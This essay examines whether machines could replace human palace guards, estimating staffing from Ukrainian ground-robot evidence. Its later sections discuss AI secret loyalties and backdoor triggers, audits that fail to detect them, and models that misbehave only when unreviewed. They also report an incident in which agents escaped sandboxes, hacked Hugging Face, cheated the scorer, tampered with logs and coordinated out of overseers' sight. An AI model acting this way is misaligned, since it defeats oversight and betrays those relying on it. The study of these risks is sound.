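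Replacing a guard's soldiers with machines would not remove its commander's ambition and could make it more dangerous. Tiani needed several hundred soldiers to surround President Bazoum, and any of them might have warned him or refused. Rifaat lost men when the Murshidi sheikhs told them to leave. An officer in command of obedient machines would not have had either problem. Machines could be safer for the ruler than soldiers who follow their commander out of personal loyalty, as Prigozhin's men and many of Hemedti's did. Machines would have no such loyalty, so a ruler who could cancel the commander's access to them might take back the force without a war.

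Replacing guards with machines would largely prevent refusals to obey orders, at least within the guard itself. Machines would not have resented Pertinax's rules about axes or held out for a better price from Julianus. But in 2011 the refusals that mattered most came from regular soldiers, and in Egypt the crisis began when the police lost control of the streets. Mubarak's Republican Guard stayed at its post throughout, and even if it had consisted of machines, he would still have needed the army or another force to control Cairo. Niger's mutineers of 2026 were also regular soldiers, and a machine guard would not have resolved their grievance over pay.

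Losing patrons and pay would affect a guard force of machines differently. Machines don't desert over wages, but a foreign supplier may stop sending parts or ammunition. Asad's army dissolved in eleven days, and a well-stocked force of machines could probably have fought for longer without new deliveries. That might have given him time to negotiate or find another patron, but the machines would not have replaced the officials and soldiers who were going home in the rest of the country.

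Against a stronger enemy, machines would help only by making the guard stronger. They might make it much stronger, because a ruler could enlarge his guard without needing more trusted recruits, which Saddam ran out of. Gaddafi's loyal brigades had no defence against NATO aircraft, and machines without good air defences would have been just as exposed. Diem's guardsmen fought until he told them to stop. Machines might have held the palace for another day, but he would still have needed somebody outside to rescue him.

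## How many people an automated guard would still need

An automated guard would have to hold a few buildings, stop armed units from reaching them and face crowds near the seat of power. Ukrainian soldiers have used armed robots to hold ground and attack Russian positions, and their experience is the best evidence so far of how many people such machines need to support them. Some differences between a palace and a battlefield would make the work easier for machines.

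### Remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

The number of people an automated guard would need depends mostly on how much its machines can do unaided. Under remote control, a person watches through the machine's cameras, drives it and fires its weapon. Under supervised autonomy, the machine moves by itself and picks out possible targets, and a person approves each attack. A fully autonomous machine selects and attacks targets without approval, but someone still has to switch it on and decide where it may fire.

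Most of Ukraine's ground robots are remote-controlled. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), their autonomous functions mostly do specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, a Ukrainian state defence-technology programme, says in UNITED24 Media that the operator still makes the key decisions.

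Machines are getting better at driving themselves. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* describes a robot that covered nearly 20 kilometres without its operator intervening. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor to build a 3D model. Scanning a route is hard near an enemy, but a palace guard could scan its own grounds at any time.

Supervised autonomy can come close to full autonomy if the supervisor has little time. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warned that a "human in the loop" was coming to mean someone who pressed a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon was doing or why. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, Israeli analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each target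 that an AI system recommended in Gaza.

Suppose one operator supervises ten machines, and all ten detect an armoured column at once. If he takes 20 seconds to decide whether each one should fire, he finishes with the last after more than three minutes. With a hundred machines he would need over half an hour. One person could perhaps watch a hundred machines on a quiet night, but during an attack he would have to approve fire for whole groups of them, and the machines would then choose most of the targets.

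Sources disagree about whether any army has used fully autonomous weapons. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has fielded combat drones that identify targets without a human operator. An article in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) finds no evidence that any nation has used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. The two may define human involvement differently, since a person still launches a drone that finds its own target.

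Some older weapons already find and attack targets on their own in a limited way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radars and destroys any it finds. Its users can expect everything it attacks to belong to the enemy, whereas a palace guard spends nearly all its time among people it must not shoot.

### What armed robots have done so far

The closest case to guard duty came in the summer of 2025, when soldiers of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade defended a road intersection for 45 days with a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun. Its operator was about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Drones watched the area, and the operator fired once someone had confirmed a threat. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military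 news agency ArmyInform, says that the Russians never took the position and that the defenders lost nobody.

Both accounts rely on the army corps that ran the operation. Both describe a single robot, but the drones needed crews too. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* also mentions command and observation posts that regularly called on the robot for help. The robot replaced the soldiers at the intersection, but an unknown number of people supported it from elsewhere.

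The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a robot with a machine gun fighting a Russian MT-LB armoured carrier at close range, and reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot near Lyman in January 2026. A guard facing a coup would want to be able to fight vehicles and take prisoners, but it would still need people to search and hold anyone who surrendered.

Robots have been worse at holding ground than at taking it. Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, describes an attack in which Ukraine's Charter Brigade drove Russian troops from their positions using only robots and drones. The brigade had rehearsed extensively and lost two machines to mud and none to Russian fire, but it still had to send soldiers to secure and hold the ground.

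According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault*, Russian channels reported a much larger attack near Lyman in late October 2026. They said Ukrainian forces sent 28 robots, 18 with anti-tank grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosives to detonate on arrival, and that Russian troops spotted the robots and stopped them with drones. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by early November, so the number and the result are uncertain.

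Such fighting is a small part of what the robots do. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* reports 31,398 missions in October 2026, four times the January figure, and says the vast majority were simple supply runs. A co-founder of Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), told Rozouvan in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* that "a very small number" of them fight.

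### Guard tasks that machines have not done

Robots have held an intersection, but there is no public record of a robot force holding a large building against soldiers trying to break in. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop these robots. Plotters who reached a palace staircase would probably be safe from most machines now in use, unless the guard had fixed guns indoors.

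No fielded system is known to have separated loyal soldiers from mutinous ones. The Droid's software, trained on footage from the war, has one mode that flags any movement and another that identifies enemy soldiers. In a coup, both sides would wear the same uniform and drive the same vehicles. A human sentry may recognise an officer's face, ask him what he is doing there and telephone a superior. A remote operator could do some of that through a camera and loudspeaker, but only if there were enough time.

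Police and border forces have used armed machines mainly under remote control and close to their own people. In 2016 Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the city of Hebron and the al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at crowds, and their software helps track targets.

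The turrets are the closest existing machines to a guard that faces protesters, but they fire from fixed points and have soldiers nearby to deal with what follows. Nobody has shown that mobile robots could clear a square full of determined people. A crowd can block a machine that moves at walking pace, cover its cameras or tip it over. Its operator might then have to choose between shooting and doing nothing, whereas a line of police can push people, argue with them, arrest them or step back.

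Israel also had remote-controlled machine guns along its fence with Gaza. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on guns, cameras and communications towers, then broke through the fence in many places. The guns' operators could not defend the border once they had lost sight of it, and too few soldiers were close enough to take over.

### Operators and repair crews

The 45-day defence suggests one operator per armed robot at any moment, not counting the people who flew the drones. Supply robots in Ukraine commonly need as much attention. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a soldier who steers one using its front camera and cannot see drones above it. Operators also prepare the robot and check its condition, according to *UGV Operator*, a recruitment notice from the Ukrainian Land Forces.

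Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writes for the Modern War Institute that in Afghanistan in 2013 he spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a ravine towards a suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of the ground just ahead of its tracks. The rest of his team waited in the open. Cameras have improved since then, but a remote operator can still need other people to watch what he cannot see.

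At the other extreme, Vision of Humanity mentions a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. Aircraft have far fewer obstacles to avoid than ground vehicles, and these drones were not under attack. According to Washington Technology, one soldier might eventually be able to control several ground robots on different missions as their autonomy improves. The published figures therefore range from one machine per operator in combat to more than 200 in a demonstration.

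Figures for repair crews are harder to use because they don't include the number of machines maintained. Rivero says that Ukrainian brigades place workshops of ten to twelve people in their unmanned-systems battalions, but he does not say how many machines each workshop looks after. A workshop of twelve would have one technician for every five robots if it maintained 60, or one for every 20 if it maintained 240. The workshops also adapt munitions for aerial drones and change radio frequencies and software when Russian jamming changes, so repairing robots is only part of their work.

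A ruler could probably manage with fewer technicians than Ukraine by buying only one or two models. BGR counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian makers, and their motors, connectors and even nuts and bolts differ. But a battalion commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* warns that a unit relying on one or two makers is stuck if a missile hits those makers or parts don't arrive from China. Buying from many makers reduces that risk but creates what he calls "logistical hell".

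### Links, power and losses

Remote operation depends on a radio or cable link, and Ukrainian crews often lose theirs. One operator told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that he took two and a half hours to guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometres because its Starlink satellite internet connection dropped every five metres. He estimated that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. His estimate concerns one unit that relied entirely on Starlink, and other crews switch between satellite, radio and fibre-optic cable.

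A guard near a palace could stay connected to its machines more easily, because it could lay buried cables to fixed guns and put relays on its own roofs. RAND points out that an enemy cannot jam a fibre-optic cable but that blasts and shrapnel can cut it. Mutinous soldiers might also know where the cables ran, because army engineers may have helped to lay them.

Batteries are another constraint at the front. Frontliner's operator needs about four hours to charge one, and deep mud and snow drain it well short of the 20-kilometre range given in the manual. When a robot stops, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat from drones to recover it. A guard machine could stay plugged in until an alarm, so power would be a problem mainly if plotters cut the mains. The ruler would then need generators, fuel and people to run them.

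Machines near a front line also break or burn in large numbers. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that its General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. The two figures cannot both be complete counts of the same thing. Rivero says drones cause most of Ukraine's own losses. An army that turned on its ruler would have drones too, and could destroy machines faster than a palace workshop could repair them.

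### A guard of 2,500 machines

A rough calculation shows how operators and technicians add up. If a guard has M machines, r machines per operator and t machines per technician, its staff is

M ÷ r + M ÷ t.

A guard of 2,500 machines would need 500 technicians if each looked after five machines. If each operator controlled one machine, the guard would also need 2,500 operators, for a total staff of 3,000. The total would fall to 750 at ten machines per operator and 525 at a hundred. The 45-day defence roughly supports the ratio of one machine per operator, but the other ratios above are assumptions. The table adds the ratio of 200 drones per operator from the demonstration, and a second column with one technician for every 20 machines.

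| Machines per operator | Operators | Total staff, one technician per 5 machines | Total staff, one technician per 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,625 |
| 10 | 250 | 750 | 375 |
| 100 | 25 | 525 | 150 |
| 200 | 13 | 513 | 138 |

Going from one machine per operator to ten cuts the staff by 2,250 people, but going from ten to a hundred cuts only 225 more. Making the machines fully autonomous would remove the last 25 operators and barely change the total. By then, nearly all the remaining staff are technicians, so better repair methods would reduce the staff more than better software for choosing targets.

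This calculation treats a machine as equal to a guardsman, but machines don't sleep. As the earlier count of bodyguards showed, filling one post day and night takes at least four people, so 2,500 guardsmen can fill about 600 posts. If a fifth of the machines were charging or under repair at any time, 750 machines could fill the same posts, and 150 technicians could maintain them. Operators would have to work in shifts as guardsmen do, so the posts would take 2,400 operators if each ran one machine, 240 if each ran ten and 24 if each ran a hundred. Including the technicians, the total staff would be 2,550, 390 or 174.

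On these assumptions, a remote-controlled guard would need about as many people as the human guard it replaced. RAND similarly concludes that remote operation in Ukraine keeps soldiers alive but does not "drastically reduce overall personnel requirements". Robots save more labour when they carry heavy loads, which sentries rarely need to do. UNITED24 Media reports that one robot can move 500 kilograms to a forward position, a job that can take up to ten soldiers.

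### Fewer loyal people among the staff

A ruler might still gain from remote control, because the staff do not all have to be loyal. The commenter under Roff's Duck of Minerva post suggested that a few armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed operators, and that the operators would not have to be so willing to die for the ruler.

The commenter also expected operators to be fewer than the police they replaced, which the Ukrainian evidence does not yet support. Suppose the guard needed 2,500 operators, one per machine, and the ruler put them in rooms of 50 with ten armed loyalists in each. He would need 50 rooms and 500 loyalists. If each operator could run ten machines, he would need five rooms and 50 loyalists, and if each could run a hundred, one room and ten loyalists. These figures cover a single shift and leave out the technicians, who handle the weapons and work in many places. Still,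 the ruler would need far fewer committed supporters than a human guard of 2,500 requires, even if the machines did not improve.

Operators can already work well away from danger, as the one who defended the intersection did. Putting them in one room makes them easier to supervise, but plotters might then only have to capture that room, or cut its cables, to stop machines all over the capital. The armed loyalists in the room would themselves be a small palace guard, with the same opportunity to betray their ruler for gain.

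Ukraine has shown that an army can record operators' work on a large scale. The Kyiv Independent reports that soldiers log every successful ground-robot mission in Delta, the military's digital battlefield map, and that their unit earns points to buy equipment. A ruler could reward operators in the same way. But a log of successes would not show why other missions failed. An operator who did not want to fire on a crowd could say he had lost the link, and nobody could prove him wrong if the connection dropped every five metres. The excuse would be much harder to believe if the link ran over a buried cable.

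Records also take time to read. They could help a ruler find an unreliable operator after a riot, but a coup may be over before anyone checks them. The ruler would need supervisors who watched the screens as events happened and understood what they saw.

Physical safety could make the operators more or less loyal. RAND notes that when an enemy destroys a robot, its operator survives, so he has less reason to run away than a guardsman under fire. But he also has less reason to fight. Soldiers trapped in a palace may resist partly because the attackers could kill them, whereas an operator in a distant office can go home. To keep him at his desk, a ruler has to rely on pay, supervision or the operator's fear of what a new government would do to him.

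### Who could stop the machines by refusing to work

Operators, technicians, software staff and suppliers could each stop some or all of the guard by refusing to cooperate, but some refusals would take effect much sooner than others. The numbers in the table are for the guard of 2,500 machines, and the figure for software staff is a guess.

| Role | People | Effect of a refusal | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
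| Operators | 25 to 2,500 | Their machines stand idle unless others take over | At once |
| Technicians | 125 to 500 | Broken machines stay broken | Weeks |
| Software and key managers | Perhaps 10 to 20 | Operators may be unable to log in or fix faults | At once or after months |
| Network supplier | Outside the guard | Remote control stops if there is no other link | At once |
| Parts suppliers | Outside the guard | Repairs stop when stocks run out | Months |

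Each operator matters more as the number of operators falls. Suppose a guard has 2,500 machines, and each operator has a 10 percent chance of refusing to fire, regardless of what the others do. With one operator per machine, about 250 would refuse, and the chance of 500 refusing is almost zero. With 25 operators running 100 machines each, there is about a one in ten chance that five or more refuse, which would idle at least 500 machines. But if someone he trusts is free to take over an idled machine, a ruler can reassign it much faster than he can replace a soldier who has walked off with his rifle.

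A strike by technicians would do little to weaken an automated guard during a one-day coup. If 2 percent of the machines broke down each day and nobody repaired them, about three-quarters would still work after two weeks. A strike would matter more during a siege or a long period of protest. In Ukraine, units modify almost every new robot before using it, according to a technology liaison officer quoted by Euromaidan Press. If an automated guard's robots needed similar work, striking technicians could also keep new ones from entering service.

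A network supplier could do damage immediately. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian forces recently lost access to the satellite service and so could no longer operate their ground robots from a distance. Soldiers had to control the robots with handheld consoles, which brought the operators back into the open. A ruler with his own cables would avoid this risk but would still depend on the technicians who maintained them.

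Parts suppliers have less immediate power, because a ruler could store magnets and motors for years. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and it has tightened export controls on rare earths since 2025.

A ruler with an automated guard would still need software staff. If the machines accepted orders only from operators with current digital keys, the people who issued the keys could stop the whole guard by refusing to work, unless the ruler let someone else issue them. If the keys never expired, a refusal would matter much less, but an operator who had changed sides could keep using his key.

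## Whose orders an automated guard would follow

The case for replacing human guards with machines assumes that the machines would always obey the ruler and nobody else. A digital key determines who may give them orders, but it doesn't ensure that they carry those orders out. A machine might secretly serve somebody else, refuse orders that break the law or its developer's rules, or act in ways that nobody intended.

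The risk depends on the type of machine. Human operators control most of the robots fighting in Ukraine, so those robots have almost no room to disobey. Machines that replaced officers as well as riflemen would have to interpret orders and make plans. The best evidence about such machines comes from software, particularly large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and AI agents, which use these models to carry out long tasks on their own.

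### Obedience to the ruler

Even a perfectly obedient machine needs a rule for orders that conflict. Suppose plotters capture a ruler and force him to tell his guard to stand down. An obedient machine would comply. Human guards might realise he was speaking under threat, although Diem's guards did surrender when he told them to in 1963. The ruler could instruct his machines in advance to ignore any such order, but then he could not stop them himself if they fired on his own troops by mistake.

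Orders also can't cover every situation, however detailed they are, because the ruler can't foresee them all. A machine that followed "let no armed man through the gate" literally would have shut out the loyal troops who rescued Diem in 1960. The more the ruler leaves to the machine's judgement, the less certain he can be of what it will do.

Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because military and government systems will attract scrutiny and pressure to follow the law, but they do expect leaders to push for such loyalty. In one scenario that Forethought published, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put his directives first, with minimal legal checks, and he succeeds despite resignations and a media outcry. A dictator would face less scrutiny than this president, so he could probably get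 openly loyal machines more easily, if someone would build them for him.

### A hidden master

A machine secretly loyal to somebody else might obey the ruler for years before acting against him. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, such loyalties vary in how often they become active and how freely the system chooses its actions. A system with a simple loyalty takes a fixed action when it receives a particular signal, while one with a more sophisticated loyalty continually looks for chances to help its master.

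Simple tampering could be enough to defeat an automated guard. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of autonomous weapons that avoid attacking any target with a certain marking. Plotters who knew the marking could wear it to get past such a guard. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI agents with their own aims are the most likely to tamper with AI systems.

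They consider simple hidden triggers feasible already, but judged in 2026 that AI models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for a master. Shortly after their report came out, AI agents at OpenAI spent days planning and cooperating without human direction. Those agents were not serving a hidden master, but models may have had more initiative than the report concluded.

A released system has already shown some partiality towards its owner. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, guard machines that a ruler buys from a foreign company might favour the company even if nobody trained them to.

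### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers test detection methods by giving models hidden behaviours and asking auditors to find them without being told what they are. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of people to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

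In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor so that they could run the test many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor questioned a model and made ten guesses, and the right answer was among them in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful extra tool had another AI write a wide range of texts for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 percent. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools.

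These figures are generous because the auditor got ten guesses, and a ruler could hardly act on ten different suspicions about his guard. But the auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

In another of the 14 behaviours, favouritism, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this by asking questions. When a tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the model generated messages from fictional users who worked for Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

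Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the closest test of a ruler's problem in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users who already held extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

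Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal itself, giving the auditor more information at each stage. The table shows the best result any method achieved on any of the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What sets off the loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
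| Whom the loyalty serves, but not what sets it off | 17% |

A suspicious ruler would usually have some idea whom to fear, which is the case in the table's last row. He could have auditors test for each suspect in turn, but 50 suspects, 100 possible triggers and 20 trial conversations for each combination would require 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would cost too much unless auditors first narrowed the list.

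Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random samples from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. When one example in eight promoted the hidden loyalty, five of the seven top-rated samples were ones that promoted it. At one in 32, only one of the three top-rated samples did, although one would be enough to start an investigation. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a skilled attacker might disguise the data. A ruler would also need the supplier to hand over its training data, and a dishonest supplier could edit it first.

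A newer method tests how readily a model learns a behaviour that it may already have. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a fraction p of the model's adjustable numbers. They then calculate

R = (behaviour score after training the fraction p) ÷ (behaviour score after training all of them).

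A high R at a small p suggests that the model already had the behaviour. Qwen3.6, a widely available model, sometimes writes that it has run code when it has not. With p at 5 percent, R was 0.64 for that behaviour. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model.

Kane and colleagues also built models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. A guard like this would behave perfectly during inspections. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved ones, but the new method could. It also distinguished seven of the *AuditBench* models from an ordinary one, but not the model that favoured Russia. An auditor using the method doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviour, but still has to guess roughly what the behaviour is. Kane and colleagues have not yet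 compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Auditors also report hidden behaviour in models that have none. In one experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a model with no implanted behaviour. Under two sets of instructions, the auditor correctly concluded in about half of the trials that the model had no hidden behaviour. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, it did so in 8 percent.

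False alarms are a serious problem if secret loyalties are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 guard systems have a hidden master, and that an auditor detects 58 percent of them but also accuses half of the honest systems. The auditor would flag 29 disloyal systems and 475 honest ones, so only about 6 percent of the accusations would be right. The two rates come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration. In the experiment that measured false alarms, most of them concerned a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which an experienced auditor could learn to ignore.

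Real cases may be harder to detect than these test models, though in one respect they might be easier. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), models trained narrowly for such experiments seem to make methods of looking inside a model appear more effective than they are. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, treats the problem as manageable because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives auditors something to look for.

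### A machine that obeys the law

An automated guard might also openly refuse its ruler's orders. Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, which direct them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, are an early attempt at building in this kind of refusal. Such a guard could be very useful to a lawful government, because it would resist a coup by officers and also refuse to help a president who cancelled an election.

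An automated guard programmed to obey the law would need a way to identify the lawful ruler. After Gabon's disputed election of 2023, such a guard would have needed some authority to determine whether Ali Bongo had won. If it relied on the election commission or the highest court, whoever controlled that body would indirectly control the guard. In a dictatorship the ruler usually controls both, and he can also change the law, so a rule to obey the law would do little to restrain him. A rule against shooting unarmed people would restrain him more, because the machines could apply it without determining who was entitled to govern.

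A ruler who had engineers remove such rules might not know whether the removal had worked. The audits suggest that a machine can behave one way in tests and another in circumstances the testers did not think of.

### A machine that obeys nobody reliably

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of the isolated computers on which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's released products.

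The agents were mainly trying to score well on a very difficult test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the expected answer, obtained by cheating. They kept going, in some cases for days, because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

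OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, but they set up an improvised message board and shared what they found. About 1,200 agents used it, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt was one of three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

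The agents also took instructions from one another, and these sometimes conflicted with the instructions that people had given. When one agent told the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, they waited. Another stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but a different agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious, according to a passage quoted by a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

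OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was. A security alert prompted a full investigation on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The monitoring OpenAI applies to its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), but the company was not using it in these tests.

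The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report covers the agents' behaviour during the attack much better than in the weeks before it.

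*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which a dozen language models acted as decision-makers in simulated military crises. Some models deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models may have treated the exercises as fiction, so the results do not show what the same models would do with real weapons.

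### From software agents to armed machines

A gun turret with a simple target-tracking program has no score to improve and cannot plan, so it could not behave like OpenAI's agents. It would fail in more ordinary ways, such as shooting the wrong person or not shooting at all. The agents also worked under conditions that an automated guard could avoid, including tasks that may have had no solution and a shared system through which they could reach the internet. A machine ordered to hold a staircase has a clear task, and its designers could leave out any connection it did not need.

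The comparison is closer for the ambitious version of the automated guard, in which AI would plan the defence, share information among thousands of machines and perhaps run the police. Those systems would need some of the abilities that made OpenAI's agents hard to contain, such as persistence, cooperation and finding ways around obstacles. Their developers would probably train them by rewarding success, and OpenAI thinks this kind of training reinforced some of its agents' cheating. A guard rewarded in exercises for reporting no intruders might learn to report none even when some were present.

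Machines would also be more likely than human guards to fail all at once. Suppose that each of 2,500 human guards has a 1 percent chance of failing in a crisis for reasons of his own. About 25 would fail, and the rest could probably cope. If 2,500 machines run the same software, and that software has a 1 percent chance of failing in a crisis, there is a 99 percent chance that none fail for this reason and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is the same, but the machines are far more likely to leave the palace undefended.

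### Is machine loyalty loyalty at all?

Some writers think that a ruler who uses AI to hold power will eventually lose power to it. One is the legal theorist Scott Veitch, who argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is becoming a source of power that law cannot reach. Law works by telling people what they ought to do and punishing them if they don't, but he argues that algorithms are neither motivated by punishment nor sensitive to it. Governments that build AI into policing, intelligence and administration therefore come to depend on something they cannot hold to account. He thinks authoritarian states are just as exposed as democracies, much as even a powerful autocrat can't stop another country's pollution from crossing his border.

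On this argument, loyalty restrains palace guards who could disobey, and a ruler can strengthen it with rewards, fear, kinship or belief. He could use none of these on machines. Hafez al-Asad ended his brother's challenge in 1984 by meeting him and reaching a settlement. If a guard of machines stopped obeying, the ruler might have nobody to bargain with.

Davidson and his co-authors describe a more extreme possibility, in which people stage a coup using AI systems without realising that the systems have aims of their own. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. Forethought's report adds that this is less likely with systems whose bad intentions are obvious, because plotters would avoid using them. If AI systems could have hidden aims, the guardianship dilemma would apply to the machines as well as to their controllers.

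The usual reply is that a ruler doesn't need true loyalty, only a guard that is more reliable than men. Human guards have betrayed rulers for nearly two thousand years, and rulers have kept hiring them because the alternative was worse. Suppose a human guard has a 3 percent chance each year of turning on its ruler, and a machine guard has a 1 percent chance. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one betrayal would be

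1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent

for the men and

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

for the machines. A ruler who believed these figures would choose the machines even if he thought "loyalty" was the wrong word for what they had.

A ruler has no good way to check estimates of the risk that an automated guard would turn on him. He can study centuries of palace coups to judge the risk from men, but no automated guard has a record. Testing could show that the machines work in the situations the testers tried. He could also start with a few machines beside a human guard and add more if they worked well, but he would then need loyal men for several more years. Machines built to act on a secret loyalty only at a particular moment could still pass the trial.

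Veitch's strongest claim, that states cannot control autonomous AI, goes further than the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents turned from their own tasks to collecting access and credentials for the group, and agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Once OpenAI understood what they were doing, it was still able to shut down the test runs, lock away the main model involved and rebuild its defences. But OpenAI was free to switch the agents off because it did not depend on them for its safety. A ruler whose machines misbehaved during a coup might have to choose between keeping a faulty guard and having none.

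### Making coups harder for rulers too

The same doubts have led researchers to propose ways to keep an automated force from serving any one person. Most are meant for democracies, where other institutions can still object to a president or minister who might want a loyal guard.

Forethought's report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and write such rules into contracts with governments. It also recommends that systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors. Before anyone relied on the systems, independent groups would try to make them break these rules. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and the rules would restore some of that protection in an automated army.

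A government can pressure a company that insists on such rules. In February 2026 the US defence department pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. One company's rules therefore do not prevent a government from buying AI elsewhere, although a public refusal alerts legislators, judges and voters to what the government has asked for.

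Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. They think a leader acting alone would find it harder to remove others, such as limits that developers build into the technology and oversight by several parts of government. They also argue that safeguards could prevent easy opportunities for a coup from arising, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw such an opportunity.

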